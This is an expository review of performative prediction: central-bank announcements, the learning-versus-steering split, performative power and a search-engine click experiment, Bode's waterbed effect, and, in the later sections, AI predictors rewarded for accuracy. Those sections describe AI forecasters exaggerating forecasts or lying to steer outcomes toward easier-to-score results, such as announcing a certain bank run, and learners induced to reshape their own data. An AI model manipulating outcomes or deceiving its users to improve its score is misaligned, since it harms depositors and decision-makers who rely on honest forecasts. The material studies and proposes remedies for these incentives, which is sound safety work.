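| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

If a bank relies entirely on the market, traders just repeat the conventional wisdom, so the bank does no better than if it ignored the market. The best weight to put on the market is 0.63, which the bank can achieve by committing to a rule in advance. Without this commitment, it takes the traders' behaviour as given and ends up with a weight of 0.71, though the loss is small in the example.

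The problem depends heavily on the assumption that the bank can't use the conventional wisdom. Morris and Shin show that a bank that could observe it and include it in the rule could subtract its influence from the market and get arbitrarily close to the true state. They don't consider this a realistic policy option.

Their 2005 article is about a central bank's announcements, and it bears more directly on an agent whose foresight and influence grow together. People pay attention to the announcements partly because they know that others do. If the bank hires more experts and forecasts better, people rely more on its announcements and less on their own information. Suppose they care equally about matching the true state and matching one another's actions, and their private information is as precise as the bank's announcement. In Morris and Shin's equations, private information has a weight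 of one third in the average action. If the announcement becomes four times as precise, that weight falls to one ninth.

The better announcement still brings the average action closer to the truth, reducing its average squared error from 0.44 to 0.20. But the bank already knows what it announced. To recover what people know independently, it would have to subtract its own announcement and multiply the remainder by nine, which would also multiply any noise in the prices by nine.

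Morris and Shin called their argument conjectural, because it is hard to measure whether a central bank's information has become worse. Among other evidence, they cited the market's response to the weekly American money supply figures. After the Federal Reserve began to emphasise these figures in October 1979, the variance of the change in Treasury bill yields around each announcement rose more than thirtyfold. Sims replied that this didn't show an overreaction, since the figures had become real news about what the Federal Reserve would do. In their 2018 paper, Morris and Shin pointed to inflation swaps, contracts whose prices reflect expected inflation. After 2014 these began to move in step with ordinary bond yields, perhaps because traders were anticipating how the central bank would react to them.

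Other economists doubted that the effect was large. In the discussion printed with the 2005 article, Alan Blinder said that companies such as Boeing and Wal-Mart would not put less effort into forecasting their own markets if the Federal Reserve revealed more of its views. Benjamin Friedman pointed out that a central bank that credibly targets inflation inevitably makes long-run inflation expectations uninformative. If it kept the target secret, those expectations would mostly reflect guesses about the target. Sims added that stable prices must lose some of their value as a signal. He considered this a good outcome, because people forecast inflation accurately when it really is stable.

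Edmund Phelps was more sympathetic to Morris and Shin. In the late 1990s, American inflation drifted down despite low unemployment, which strengthened his belief that the economy could temporarily sustain lower unemployment than before. He argued that this clue would have disappeared if the Federal Reserve had held inflation at a fixed target. Sims answered that the Federal Reserve would have needed surprisingly low interest rates to keep inflation up to the target, and that those rates would have provided the same information. Similarly, someone in a room kept at 20 degrees can tell from the gas meter how cold it is outside, but only if they know how much heat the furnace gives per unit of gas. They can't learn that from records in which the room was always at 20 degrees.

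## Steering the world to make it easier to predict

A restaurant owner who can't tell how many people will come on a Friday can study past Fridays, or can start taking bookings. Studying the past improves the forecast. Bookings change what customers do, so there is less left to forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two routes to accuracy learning and steering. If φ (phi) is the model an agent uses now and θ is one it might use instead, then

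error of θ on its own data = error of θ on today's data + change in that error once the world responds to θ

Learning lowers the first term on the right and steering lowers the second. The second term is always zero for an agent with no influence.

A new way to affect outcomes can't raise the lowest prediction error an agent can achieve, as long as the agent is free not to use it. The agent could carry on as before and make the same errors. The lowest achievable error will fall if any use of the new influence makes outcomes more regular. But an agent can't always choose not to use its influence. If a navigation company grows from 2% of drivers to half of them, it can't publish the same forecast as before and expect the same traffic.

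Steering lowers the error only if it narrows the spread of outcomes. In the one-line model, the forecast moves only the average outcome, so no choice of forecast removes the noise. Changing the probability of a yes-or-no event usually changes the spread too. An event with a 90% chance, for example, varies less than one with a 50% chance and is easier to predict.

### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues give an example small enough to solve exactly. Before each toss of a coin, the forecaster sees a signal X, which is either +1 or −1, and announces that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX. The actual chance is

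1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ (between 0 and 1/2) measures how much the signal reveals about the coin, and ε is the feedback slope, meaning that raising the announced chance by one point raises the actual chance by ε points. Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be less than 1/2 − μ, which keeps the actual chance below 1.

Take the case X = +1, since X = −1 is its mirror image. If the actual chance is p and the announced chance is q, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first part is the coin's own variance and the second is the penalty for announcing the wrong chance. Putting in p = 1/2 + μ + εθ and q = 1/2 + θ gives

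error = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

A forecaster that keeps retraining on its own results stops changing its forecast when the announced and actual chances agree. This happens when θ = μ + εθ, so the stable forecast has θ = μ/(1 − ε). Its error is 1/4 − μ²/(1 − ε)². The performatively optimal forecast, which has the lowest error, has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) and an error of 1/4 − μ²/(1 − 2ε). The table shows both forecasts for μ = 0.1 and X = +1.

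| Slope ε | Stable forecast | Its error | Optimal forecast | Actual chance | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 57.7% | 0.2441 | 56.3% | 58.1% | 0.2438 |
| 0 | 60% | 0.2400 | 60% | 60% | 0.2400 |
| 0.3 | 64.3% | 0.2296 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

Someone who ignored the signal and always announced 50% would have an error of 0.25. Without influence, the forecaster improves on that by 0.01. With a slope of 0.3, the improvement is about 0.02 for the stable forecast and 0.025 for the optimal one, so here influence makes the world easier to predict.

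The optimal forecaster is miscalibrated, because it announces 75% when heads comes up 67.5% of the time. This exaggeration pushes the coin further from 50–50, which cuts its variance by 0.0102 compared with the stable forecast. The gap between the announced and actual chances adds 0.0056 to the expected squared error, so the net reduction is 0.0046.

With a slope of −0.3, the coin moves away from the forecast and towards 50–50, and even the best forecast has a larger error than it would if the forecaster had no influence. The two slopes represent equally strong influence, so the strength of an agent's influence doesn't determine whether it reduces forecast error.

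This result depends on the forecaster being judged on the same figure it uses to influence the outcome. Suppose it could announce one chance and privately forecast another. With a slope of 0.3, it could announce 100%, which raises the actual chance to 75%, and privately forecast 75%, giving an error of 0.1875. With a slope of −0.3, it could get the same result by announcing 0%. An agent that can separate its actions from its forecasts can therefore benefit from either kind of feedback while keeping its private forecasts calibrated. The coin forecaster would have to mislead its audience to do this, but a government or a large fund can often act through laws or purchases instead.

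### Finding the optimal forecast

Retraining can't find the optimal forecast, because each round treats the latest data as given. To find it, the forecaster needs to know μ and ε separately. Suppose it announces 60% for a while and heads comes up 63% of the time, then announces 70% and heads comes up 66% of the time. Raising the forecast by ten points raised the frequency of heads by three points, so ε is 0.3. Then μ is 0.1 and the optimal forecast is 75%.

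*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) extends this idea to models with many settings. The agent first deploys models with randomly chosen settings and uses ordinary least squares to estimate how the data shift in response. It also deploys a model with every setting at zero, to see the data without feedback. It then uses these estimates to simulate the data each candidate model would produce, and chooses the candidate with the lowest simulated error.

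The two-stage method assumes that the data shift in proportion to the settings. Where that is true, it needs far fewer samples than trial and error, which makes small changes to the current model and keeps those that help. With d settings, the number of samples needed to get within Δ of the lowest possible error grows as d/Δ for the two-stage method and roughly as d²/Δ² for trial and error. For 100 settings and a Δ of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is ten thousand samples against a hundred million.

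Miller and colleagues tried both methods on the simulated bank that Perdomo and colleagues had used for retraining. With weak feedback, the two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while trial and error had not quite finished after a million. Both gave clearly more accurate models than retraining. With very strong feedback, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, and trial and error failed. But the simulated applicants respond exactly as the two-stage method assumes, so this test is close to a best case for it.

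Searching for the optimum is also much easier if the error curve has a single valley. In the coin example, the curve bends upwards only if 1 − 2ε is positive, so the slope ε must be below one half. Miller and colleagues prove more generally that if the world's response to a mixture of two models is suitably regular, the curve has a single valley whenever ε is at most γ/(2β), which is half the limit for retraining. For some kinds of response, the curve has a single valley however strong the feedback is. One of their examples is an election in which a forecast of a large margin discourages people from voting.

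### When the stable model is the worst one

When feedback is between the two limits, retraining settles down but may do so at a bad choice. Miller and colleagues construct an example that one can read as a shop choosing how much to advertise. The amount of advertising, θ, is between 0 and 1, custom is 0.75 × θ, and profit is θ × custom − θ²/2. An owner who takes last month's custom as fixed expects to maximize profit by setting θ equal to it. Starting from 1, the owner cuts advertising to 0.75, then 0.56, and so on toward zero. Profit falls from 0.25 to 0.14 to 0.08 and also approaches zero, the lowest profit any choice could bring.

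Forecast errors can behave in the same way. Suppose a manager forecasts how many hours a task will take, and the work expands to fill the time, so that the mean and standard deviation of the actual hours both equal the forecast. Every forecast is then stable and right on average, but the typical error is ten hours for a forecast of ten hours and only one hour for a forecast of one.

In another of their examples, the forecast affects only the spread of the outcome. The outcome averages 10 whatever the forecast is, and its standard deviation equals the forecast. The stable forecast is 10, and its average squared error is 100. A forecast of 5 is too low by 5 on average, but its average squared error is only 50.

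These cases are deliberately extreme. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when feedback is weak, provided that the loss curves strongly enough and doesn't change too fast with the data. An agent with little influence therefore loses little by retraining and ignoring steering, but it has more to gain from experiments as its influence grows.

### Performative power

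How much an agent can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = largest value, over actions f in F, of (1/n) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over the n people the firm deals with. For each person u, z(u) is their data now, z_f(u) is what their data would be if the firm took action f, and dist measures the distance between the two. E averages over chance. F is the set of actions under consideration, such as all the ranking rules a video site might adopt. One firm can have many kinds of performative power, because the investigator chooses which people, actions and data to study. A video site may have a lot of power over what people watch and less over what film-makers produce.

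A firm with little performative power can gain little by steering people's data rather than just learning from past data. If no action moves people's data by more than P on average, the data under any two models are at most 2P apart. Let L be the fastest rate at which the loss changes as the data change. Evaluating a model on data produced under a different model then misstates its loss by at most 2LP. A firm that picks the best model on past data can misjudge both its chosen model and the optimal one by this much, so its loss is at most 4LP above the lowest it could reach by steering. For a probability forecast of a yes-or-no event with squared error, L is 1. If the firm can shift outcomes by only one percentage point, steering can reduce its error by at most 0.04, and the actual reduction may be far smaller. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a price taker, a seller too small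 to affect the market price.

Power in this sense comes partly from a lack of alternatives. In a model by Hardt and colleagues, people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision, such as a good ranking, as long as the decision is worth more to them than the effort of changing. If the decision is worth 100 and another service offers them something worth 90, they will put in effort worth at most 10. A monopolist's power is greatest when the alternatives are worthless and it can set a separate rule for each person.

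When two firms compete, their power over what people do can vanish. Suppose their services are perfect substitutes and each firm accepts anyone whose score is above a threshold. The firm with the higher threshold loses its customers, so both lower their thresholds until neither can go lower without making a loss. Neither firm can then change what people do without losing money. This result assumes that customers compare the firms perfectly and switch without effort or expense, which is rarely true of real platforms.

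Hardt and colleagues also consider a market in which people are spread evenly among many firms, and each firm is judged on the outcomes of the whole population. Applied to the coin, with C identical firms, this gives each firm a forecast with

θ = μ / (1 − ε − ε/C)

A single firm announces the optimal 75%. With two firms, each announces 68.2% and the actual chance is 65.5%. With ten, the figures are 64.9% and 64.5%, close to the stable forecast. Competition makes the forecasts more honest and slightly less accurate, since each firm gets only a share of the benefit from pushing the coin. If the firms colluded, they would announce 75% again.

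### Measuring a search engine's power

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how far search engines can steer clicks. The question had come up in a European antitrust case against Google, which had moved rival price-comparison services down its search results and shown its own in a prominent box. The European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for this in 2017, and the European Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

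The researchers had no access to Google's ranking system, so they wrote a Chrome extension. For each new search, the extension chose an arrangement at random and applied it before the page became visible. If a participant repeated a search, it kept the same arrangement. It could leave the page unchanged, swap two of the top three results, or hide the advertisements and shopping boxes, but it never added anything. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms. The researchers discarded each person's first four days of data, in case people behaved differently while they were still aware of the study.

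Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants produced 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google. Google's first result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, more than half of its clicks. Performative power over clicks on the first result, measured as a change in probability, is therefore at least 0.27.

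Shopping boxes and advertisements added to the effect. A result lost 66% of its clicks if it moved from first to second place and Google also added both to the page. Searches with a shopping box made up only 3.2% of the data. The researchers also considered a shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, most of them while it ranks in the top two. They estimated that, under their assumptions, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

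In every arrangement, whichever result was placed first got the most clicks on average. Judged by clicks alone, each order would have looked roughly correct, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe these orders as close to performatively stable. Google's order did contain real information, since its first result got more clicks in first place than other results did when they were placed first. But a search engine that ranked pages by past clicks would partly be measuring the effect of its own earlier rankings.

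The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. The results for Bing come from only about 600 searches. The experiment also measured only how far clicks move. It shows that a search engine can steer people, but not how much more predictable they become.

### The waterbed effect

Many agents steer by reacting: they watch an outcome and push back when it drifts. Control engineers know that this has a price. Suppose an agent can respond only to the previous round, and

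outcome = disturbance − k × previous outcome

When k is 0.5, a disturbance that stays at 3 for many rounds leaves an outcome of 2, so the agent has removed a third of it. But if the disturbance alternates between 3 and −3, the outcome alternates between 6 and −6, because the disturbance has reversed by the time the agent responds, and the response adds to it.

The engineer Hendrik Bode found a general law behind this. Let S(ω) be the size of the swings in the outcome divided by the size of the swings in the disturbance, when the disturbance rises and falls at frequency ω. For a system that moves in rounds, as Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, set out,

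∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0, taken over ω from 0 to 2π

ln S is negative at frequencies where feedback shrinks disturbances, so it must be positive at others, where feedback amplifies them. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another. The law assumes that effects are proportional to their causes and add up, that the system's rules don't change, and that the system is stable both with and without the feedback. The agent's response must also take at least one round, since an agent that reacted instantly could shrink every disturbance by the same factor.

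If the system is unstable on its own, the balance is worse. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing (2016)* explains the effect with a stick that falls unless someone keeps moving to hold it up. For such a system, the integral equals 2π times the sum of ln p, where each p is a factor by which deviations would grow per round without control. In Emami-Naeini and de Roover's example of a magnetically levitated object, p is 1.22. Feedback keeps the object in place but multiplies disturbances by a geometric average of 1.22 over all frequencies.

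In continuous time, suppression and amplification balance exactly only if the response also fades quickly enough at high frequencies. In a companion paper, Emami-Naeini and de Roover work through a system that doesn't meet this condition, where suppression outweighs amplification.

Feedback can still be useful when the integral is zero, because most disturbances may occur at the frequencies it suppresses. The table compares the agent above with one that does nothing. A "lasting" disturbance keeps 90% of its value from one round to the next, and a "brief" one keeps none. In both cases, the new, unforeseeable part of each round's disturbance has a variance of 1.

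| Disturbance | Measure | No feedback | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting | Variance of outcomes | 5.26 | 2.66 |
| Lasting | Error variance, one round ahead | 1 | 1 |
| Lasting | Error variance, two rounds ahead | 1.81 | 1.16 |
| Brief | Variance of outcomes | 1 | 1.33 |
| Brief | Error variance, one round ahead | 1 | 1 |
| Brief | Error variance, two rounds ahead | 1 | 1.25 |

The error one round ahead never changes, as with the thermostat, because only the new disturbance can surprise the agent. Bode's law generalizes this. Andrey Kolmogorov proved that the error of the best forecast one round ahead depends only on the average, over all frequencies, of the logarithm of the outcome's variance at each frequency. When Bode's integral is zero, feedback leaves that average, and therefore the error, unchanged.

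Forecasts further ahead can improve because the agent has time to offset part of what it didn't foresee, but only if disturbances last long enough for a late response to be useful. Reacting more strongly soon stops helping, too. With k at 0.9, the agent removes 47% of a constant disturbance instead of 33%, but it multiplies an alternating one by ten instead of two.

### Tuned to the expected shocks

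An agent can also rearrange the world before anything goes wrong. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle studied what happens when a designer does this well, and called the result highly optimized tolerance. In one of their models, trees stand on a grid, and a spark burns the tree it hits along with every tree connected to it. They compared random planting with layouts that save as much timber as possible given where sparks usually fall. The best layouts are dense blocks of trees with thin firebreaks between them, mostly where sparks are common. These forests lose much less timber than random ones, but they can lose a great deal if sparks begin to fall elsewhere or a firebreak has a gap.

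A smaller example shows the trade-off. Two woods of 100 hectares each lie on either side of a river, and nine out of ten sparks fall in the eastern one. A manager has ten firebreaks to divide the woods into blocks, and each fire burns one block. Average loss is lowest with eight firebreaks in the east and two in the west, which split the eastern wood into nine equal blocks and the western wood into three. The average fire then burns 13.3 hectares. With five firebreaks in each wood, every fire burns 16.7 hectares. If the pattern reverses and nine out of ten sparks fall in the west, the average loss rises to 31.1 hectares with the uneven layout but stays at 16.7 with the even one.

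The even layout is also easier to forecast because its fires are all the same size. A manager who wants small losses and one who wants accurate forecasts would therefore build different forests. The tuned forest is more fragile because its manager relied on the old pattern of sparks. A manager with less control over the land could not have relied on that pattern so heavily.

### From models to societies

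Societies don't meet Bode's conditions, because people rarely respond in exact proportion to what an agent does, and they change how they respond once they notice a pattern. We therefore can't assume that a central bank or a government faces the same exact balance between suppression and amplification. Its trade-off could be better or worse. But the reason for the trade-off still applies, since anyone who reacts late will sometimes push in the wrong direction, and a stronger push then does more harm.

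Bode's law also doesn't cover every way of steering. The restaurant's bookings stop customers from causing a surprise, rather than offsetting it after it has happened. Timetables, standard contracts and rationing can work in the same way, and an agent powerful enough to impose them could probably make much of ordinary life more regular. Carlson and Doyle's forests suggest that such an agent should worry about shocks it didn't plan for. Their model doesn't show that power itself makes a system fragile, because the manager could have spread the firebreaks evenly and lost an extra 3.3 hectares per fire. But an agent that judges itself by its average error in normal years has little reason to accept a larger average error in exchange for protection against unplanned shocks.

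The coin is the least realistic of these models because its response to forecasts never changes. People who noticed that heads came up only 67.5% of the time after a forecast of 75% would begin to discount the forecasts, and the slope would fall. They might also leave. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes to search results small for this reason. An earlier experiment on Bing, used as evidence in the European Commission's investigation, ended after one week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

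## Predictors rewarded for accuracy that influence the outcome

The coin forecaster in the previous section announced a 75% chance of heads when the actual chance was 67.5%, because the exaggeration lowered its error. An AI system could have the same reason to influence events if its owners reward it for accuracy and people act on its forecasts. This matters for oracle AI, a proposal to build systems that only make predictions, in the hope that they will be safer than systems that pursue their own goals.

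### Two correct forecasts of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the chance that a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 50%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 20%. If it is 50% or more, many depositors withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. Both 20% and 95% are fixed points, so either forecast would be accurate if published.

The newspaper judges the system by its average squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. When a forecast p equals the actual probability of a run, this error is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a forecast of 20% and 0.0475 for a forecast of 95%. A system that minimizes its error will therefore publish 95%, and the bank will probably fail.

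The harm to depositors doesn't affect this choice. If a run would cost them $100 million, publishing 95% instead of 20% raises their expected loss from $20 million to $95 million, but the squared errors are the same as if a run cost nothing. The scoring rule doesn't reward runs either. Among correct forecasts, the one furthest from 50% has the lowest squared error on average, so if the two correct forecasts were 5% and 80%, the system would publish 5%.

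This behavior would be hard to catch. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that self-fulfilling predictions are a special problem because they deflect scrutiny by coming true. The newspaper's forecasts would be well calibrated, like those of the model that led doctors to withdraw treatment.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is rarely honest

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if reporting their true beliefs always gives forecasters their best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Squared error, with a minus sign so that higher is better, is strictly proper when forecasts don't affect outcomes. If the chance of rain is 70% and a forecaster announces q, the expected squared error is 0.21 + (0.7 − q)², which is lowest when q is 0.7.

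Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens when forecasts do affect outcomes. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public, which makes it a fixed point. As with the coin, the expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus a penalty for announcing the wrong chance. At a fixed point the penalty is zero, and it stays very small for forecasts close by, because it depends on the square of the gap. The variance usually changes in direct proportion to the move. So a forecaster can usually lower its total error by moving slightly away from the fixed point, in whichever direction makes the outcome more certain. Unless the best forecast is 0% or 100%, it satisfies

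announced chance − actual chance = slope × (announced chance − 50%)

For the coin, this gives a gap of 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 percentage points, which is the exaggeration in the example. The gap is zero only if the slope is zero at that forecast or the forecast is 50%. In the newspaper example, the chance of a run depends only on whether the forecast reaches 50%, so the slope is zero at both fixed points and the best forecast was honest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule and under fairly mild assumptions about how the world might respond, a best forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome zero probability.

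They also describe a bank whose depositors react more gradually. If the system announces a chance p, the actual chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

This bank has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table gives the expected squared error for these and for two dishonest forecasts.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
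| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have equal errors. But a system that minimizes squared error would announce that a run is certain, which is untrue and the most damaging forecast it could make.

### How far the forecasts can be off

For a yes-or-no event and squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound implies that the gap between the announced and actual chances is at most half the steepest slope of the actual chance as a function of the announced one. With a slope of 0.3, the gap can reach 15 percentage points. For example, if the only fixed point is about 79%, the best-scoring forecast is 100%, and the actual chance is then 85%.

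Their simulations show that the largest gap reaches this bound for slopes up to 0.5 but shrinks at higher slopes, because the actual chance follows the forecast closely and no forecast can go above 100%. Suppose the slope is 0.9 and the only fixed point is 60%. If the system announces 100%, the actual chance rises to 96%. The forecast is off by only four points, but it has made the event 36 points more likely than an honest forecast would have. So a very influential predictor can have small errors and still be a poor guide to what would have happened had it not exaggerated.

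Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes in 948 randomly generated worlds. The average distance between the announced and actual probabilities was 0.10, roughly equivalent to overstating one outcome by seven points and understating another by seven. In a quarter of the worlds it was at least 0.138. Inaccuracy correlated only modestly with the strength of the predictor's influence (about 0.31) and more strongly with how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal chances (0.41). In these toy worlds, outcome probabilities change linearly with the forecast, so the figures don't indicate how large a real system's errors would be.

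For yes-or-no events, if the slope has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a different scoring rule that keeps the gap as small as desired. But the rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near two thirds and a few cents for the same error near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect, and that no rule can provide it for three or more outcomes. Such a rule also still gives the forecaster a reason to prefer the highest or lowest of several fixed points. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts. He also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and he constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it within his model.

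### From scoring rules to language models

Developers commonly train language models to predict text, scoring them with the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. If the text already exists, the model's predictions can't change it, so an honest prediction earns the best expected score. The incentive to manipulate appears when the model's predictions affect the events used to score it.

Even then, a model might never act on the incentive. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes four ways it could. A model might search through possible predictions and pick the one with the highest expected score. Developers or market competition might favour models whose predictions came true, whatever the reason. A model trained only on historical data might keep aiming for accuracy after deployment, when it knows it can influence the outcome. Or developers might replace current training methods,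 which adjust models gradually, with one that doesn't.

For the worst case, Hudson cites a 2023 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues and notes that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". This claim is about what a reward for accuracy could favour in an extremely powerful system, and isn't evidence that any existing language model tries to make people predictable. Such a system would need enough influence to kill people, and training that led it to use that influence to improve its score.

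### Learning systems that change their own data

Experimental evidence supports the second of Hudson's routes, in which selection favours predictors that influence outcomes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning systems would improve their scores by changing the data they had to predict. They call the incentive to do this hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there.

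In the first test, a learner forecasts two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest forecasts of zero give an average total squared error of 2 per round. A learner that always forecasts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its average error on that number but removes all of its error on the first, so its total is about 1.25.

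Ordinary training passed the test because it adjusts each forecast to reduce the error in the current round, and the benefit of forecasting above 0.5 comes only in the next round. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This often led to forecasts above 0.5. A learner that happens to forecast above 0.5 has an easier task afterwards, so it scores well and the procedure copies it, whether or not the learner models how its forecasts affect the task.

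In the second test, a learner repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set up the learners to maximize only the current reward, so they should never have cooperated. Some cooperated anyway, including some that used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience.

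They also simulated a news site whose recommendations change what users like and which users stay. Recommenders with population-based training changed users' interests sooner, faster and by more than recommenders without it, and changed the mix of users more at the same level of accuracy. The simulation's rules guaranteed that recommendations would change users, so the result shows only that the training method increased the change. These are early results from very small tests and one simulation, and they don't show how often commercial systems behave this way.

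### Whether recommenders make people more predictable

The simulated news site shows how recommendation systems could make their users more predictable, as people often say they do, but a simulation can't show whether this happens to real people. Krueger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which seeing a fake news story made people more likely to think it was accurate. In the search-engine experiment in the previous section, moving a result up the page brought it many more clicks. Both studies show that what a system displays can influence people, but neither measured whether people became easier to predict.

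A change in someone's tastes can make them easier or harder to predict. Suppose a reader who used to click on 5% of football stories starts clicking on 40%. The variance of each click rises from 0.0475 to 0.24, so the reader is harder to predict. If the click rate then reaches 98%, the variance falls to about 0.02. A system that widens people's interests might therefore increase its own errors.

Better forecasts on a real site wouldn't prove the claim either, since the mix of users may have changed. Suppose a site's forecasts have an average squared error of 0.05 for 50 users and 0.25 for another 50, or 0.15 overall. If half of the less predictable group leaves, the overall error falls to about 0.12, although nobody has become more predictable. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar feedback loop in which a model's decisions shrink some groups until, in extreme cases, they vanish from its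 training data.

The site's records can mislead in another way. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* gives the example of police forces that send extra patrols to places where a computer predicts crime. Police then record more crime there, even if the amount of crime hasn't changed. Similarly, a site that shows a reader mostly football stories will record mostly clicks on football, whatever else the reader might have enjoyed.

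A better test would randomly assign people to a personalized or an unpersonalized feed for several months. Researchers would then show everyone in both groups, including people who had stopped using the site, the same random selection of items, and compare how accurately equally well-trained models predicted each group's clicks. If the personalized group were easier to predict, that would be good evidence for the claim.

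### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

One way to remove the incentive to manipulate is to score a forecast only when it can't influence anyone. In Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, the system makes a forecast, and its owners then decide at random whether to read it or seal it until the outcome is known. They score only the sealed forecasts. Influencing readers can't improve the system's score, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the forecast.

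But people usually want a forecast so that they can act on it, and the oracle's forecast may be wrong once they do. On the road where the delay is 30 minutes minus half the forecast, the oracle would forecast 30 minutes, and drivers who read this would find a delay of 15. The oracle can also cause harm without any incentive to. Suppose the chance of a run on the newspaper's bank is 60% if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle will forecast 60%, and publishing this will raise the chance to 95%.

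Sealing forecasts also has drawbacks. If the owners seal one forecast in fifty, the system has to make about 5,000 forecasts to receive 100 scores, and the owners have to act without the system's advice in each sealed case. For rare events such as bank runs, learning this way could take a very long time.

### Training that ignores the forecast's effects

Developers can instead let people read the forecasts but train the system as if its forecasts didn't affect the outcomes. This is the repeated correction described earlier, which leads to fixed points under suitable conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues think this method is probably safer than rewarding the system for its score after the world reacts, because the system's forecasts are honest and it doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal.

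However, the system may still settle on a harmful fixed point. In the example of the bank with gradual reactions, if each new forecast equals the actual chance of a run that resulted from the previous forecast, the forecasts settle at 10% when the first one is below 60% and at 90% when it is above. The system's reward doesn't favor a run, but the system can still cause one if its first forecast is too high.

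Developers can also bring the incentive back by accident. Krueger and colleagues showed that it returned when they added population-based training to a method that had passed their test. The same could happen if developers tried many training settings and kept those that gave the best accuracy over a long period. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners among several copies of the environment, so that if one learner made its data easier to predict, another would benefit. This worked in both small tests but not in the simulated news site.

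Another approach is to change what the score measures. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring a forecaster on an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the actual probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, one can make such an estimate from two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, that follow the same forecast p:

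estimated squared gap = (p − y₁) × (p − y₂)

Its average is exactly (p − f(p))², where f(p) is the actual chance after a forecast of p. This leaves out the variance, which gave the system a reason to make outcomes more certain. In the newspaper example, forecasts of 20% and 95% would both have an expected score of zero, so the system would have no reason to prefer the run or to avoid it. The newspaper would also need two independent outcomes with the same probability, but a particular bank faces a particular crisis only once.

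### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecaster can also predict what would happen under each response people might make. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government orders social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. Distancing prevents the cases, and without it there are many, so no single forecast can be correct. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the government does.

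Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how people react, this method guarantees a correct forecast only if the stated conditions cover every way the forecast affects the outcome. Covering them all may be difficult. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could predict a borrower's risk of default separately for each interest rate. This would account for the effect of the rate itself, but not for applicants who rearrange their finances because they know the model exists.

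Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a new way to manipulate decisions. Hudson uses an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which a decision-maker must choose between two actions and wants the one more likely to succeed. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second has 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome of the chosen action. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks the first action and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the second, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56 because the second action's result is more certain. The lie goes undetected because the decision-maker never tries the first action.

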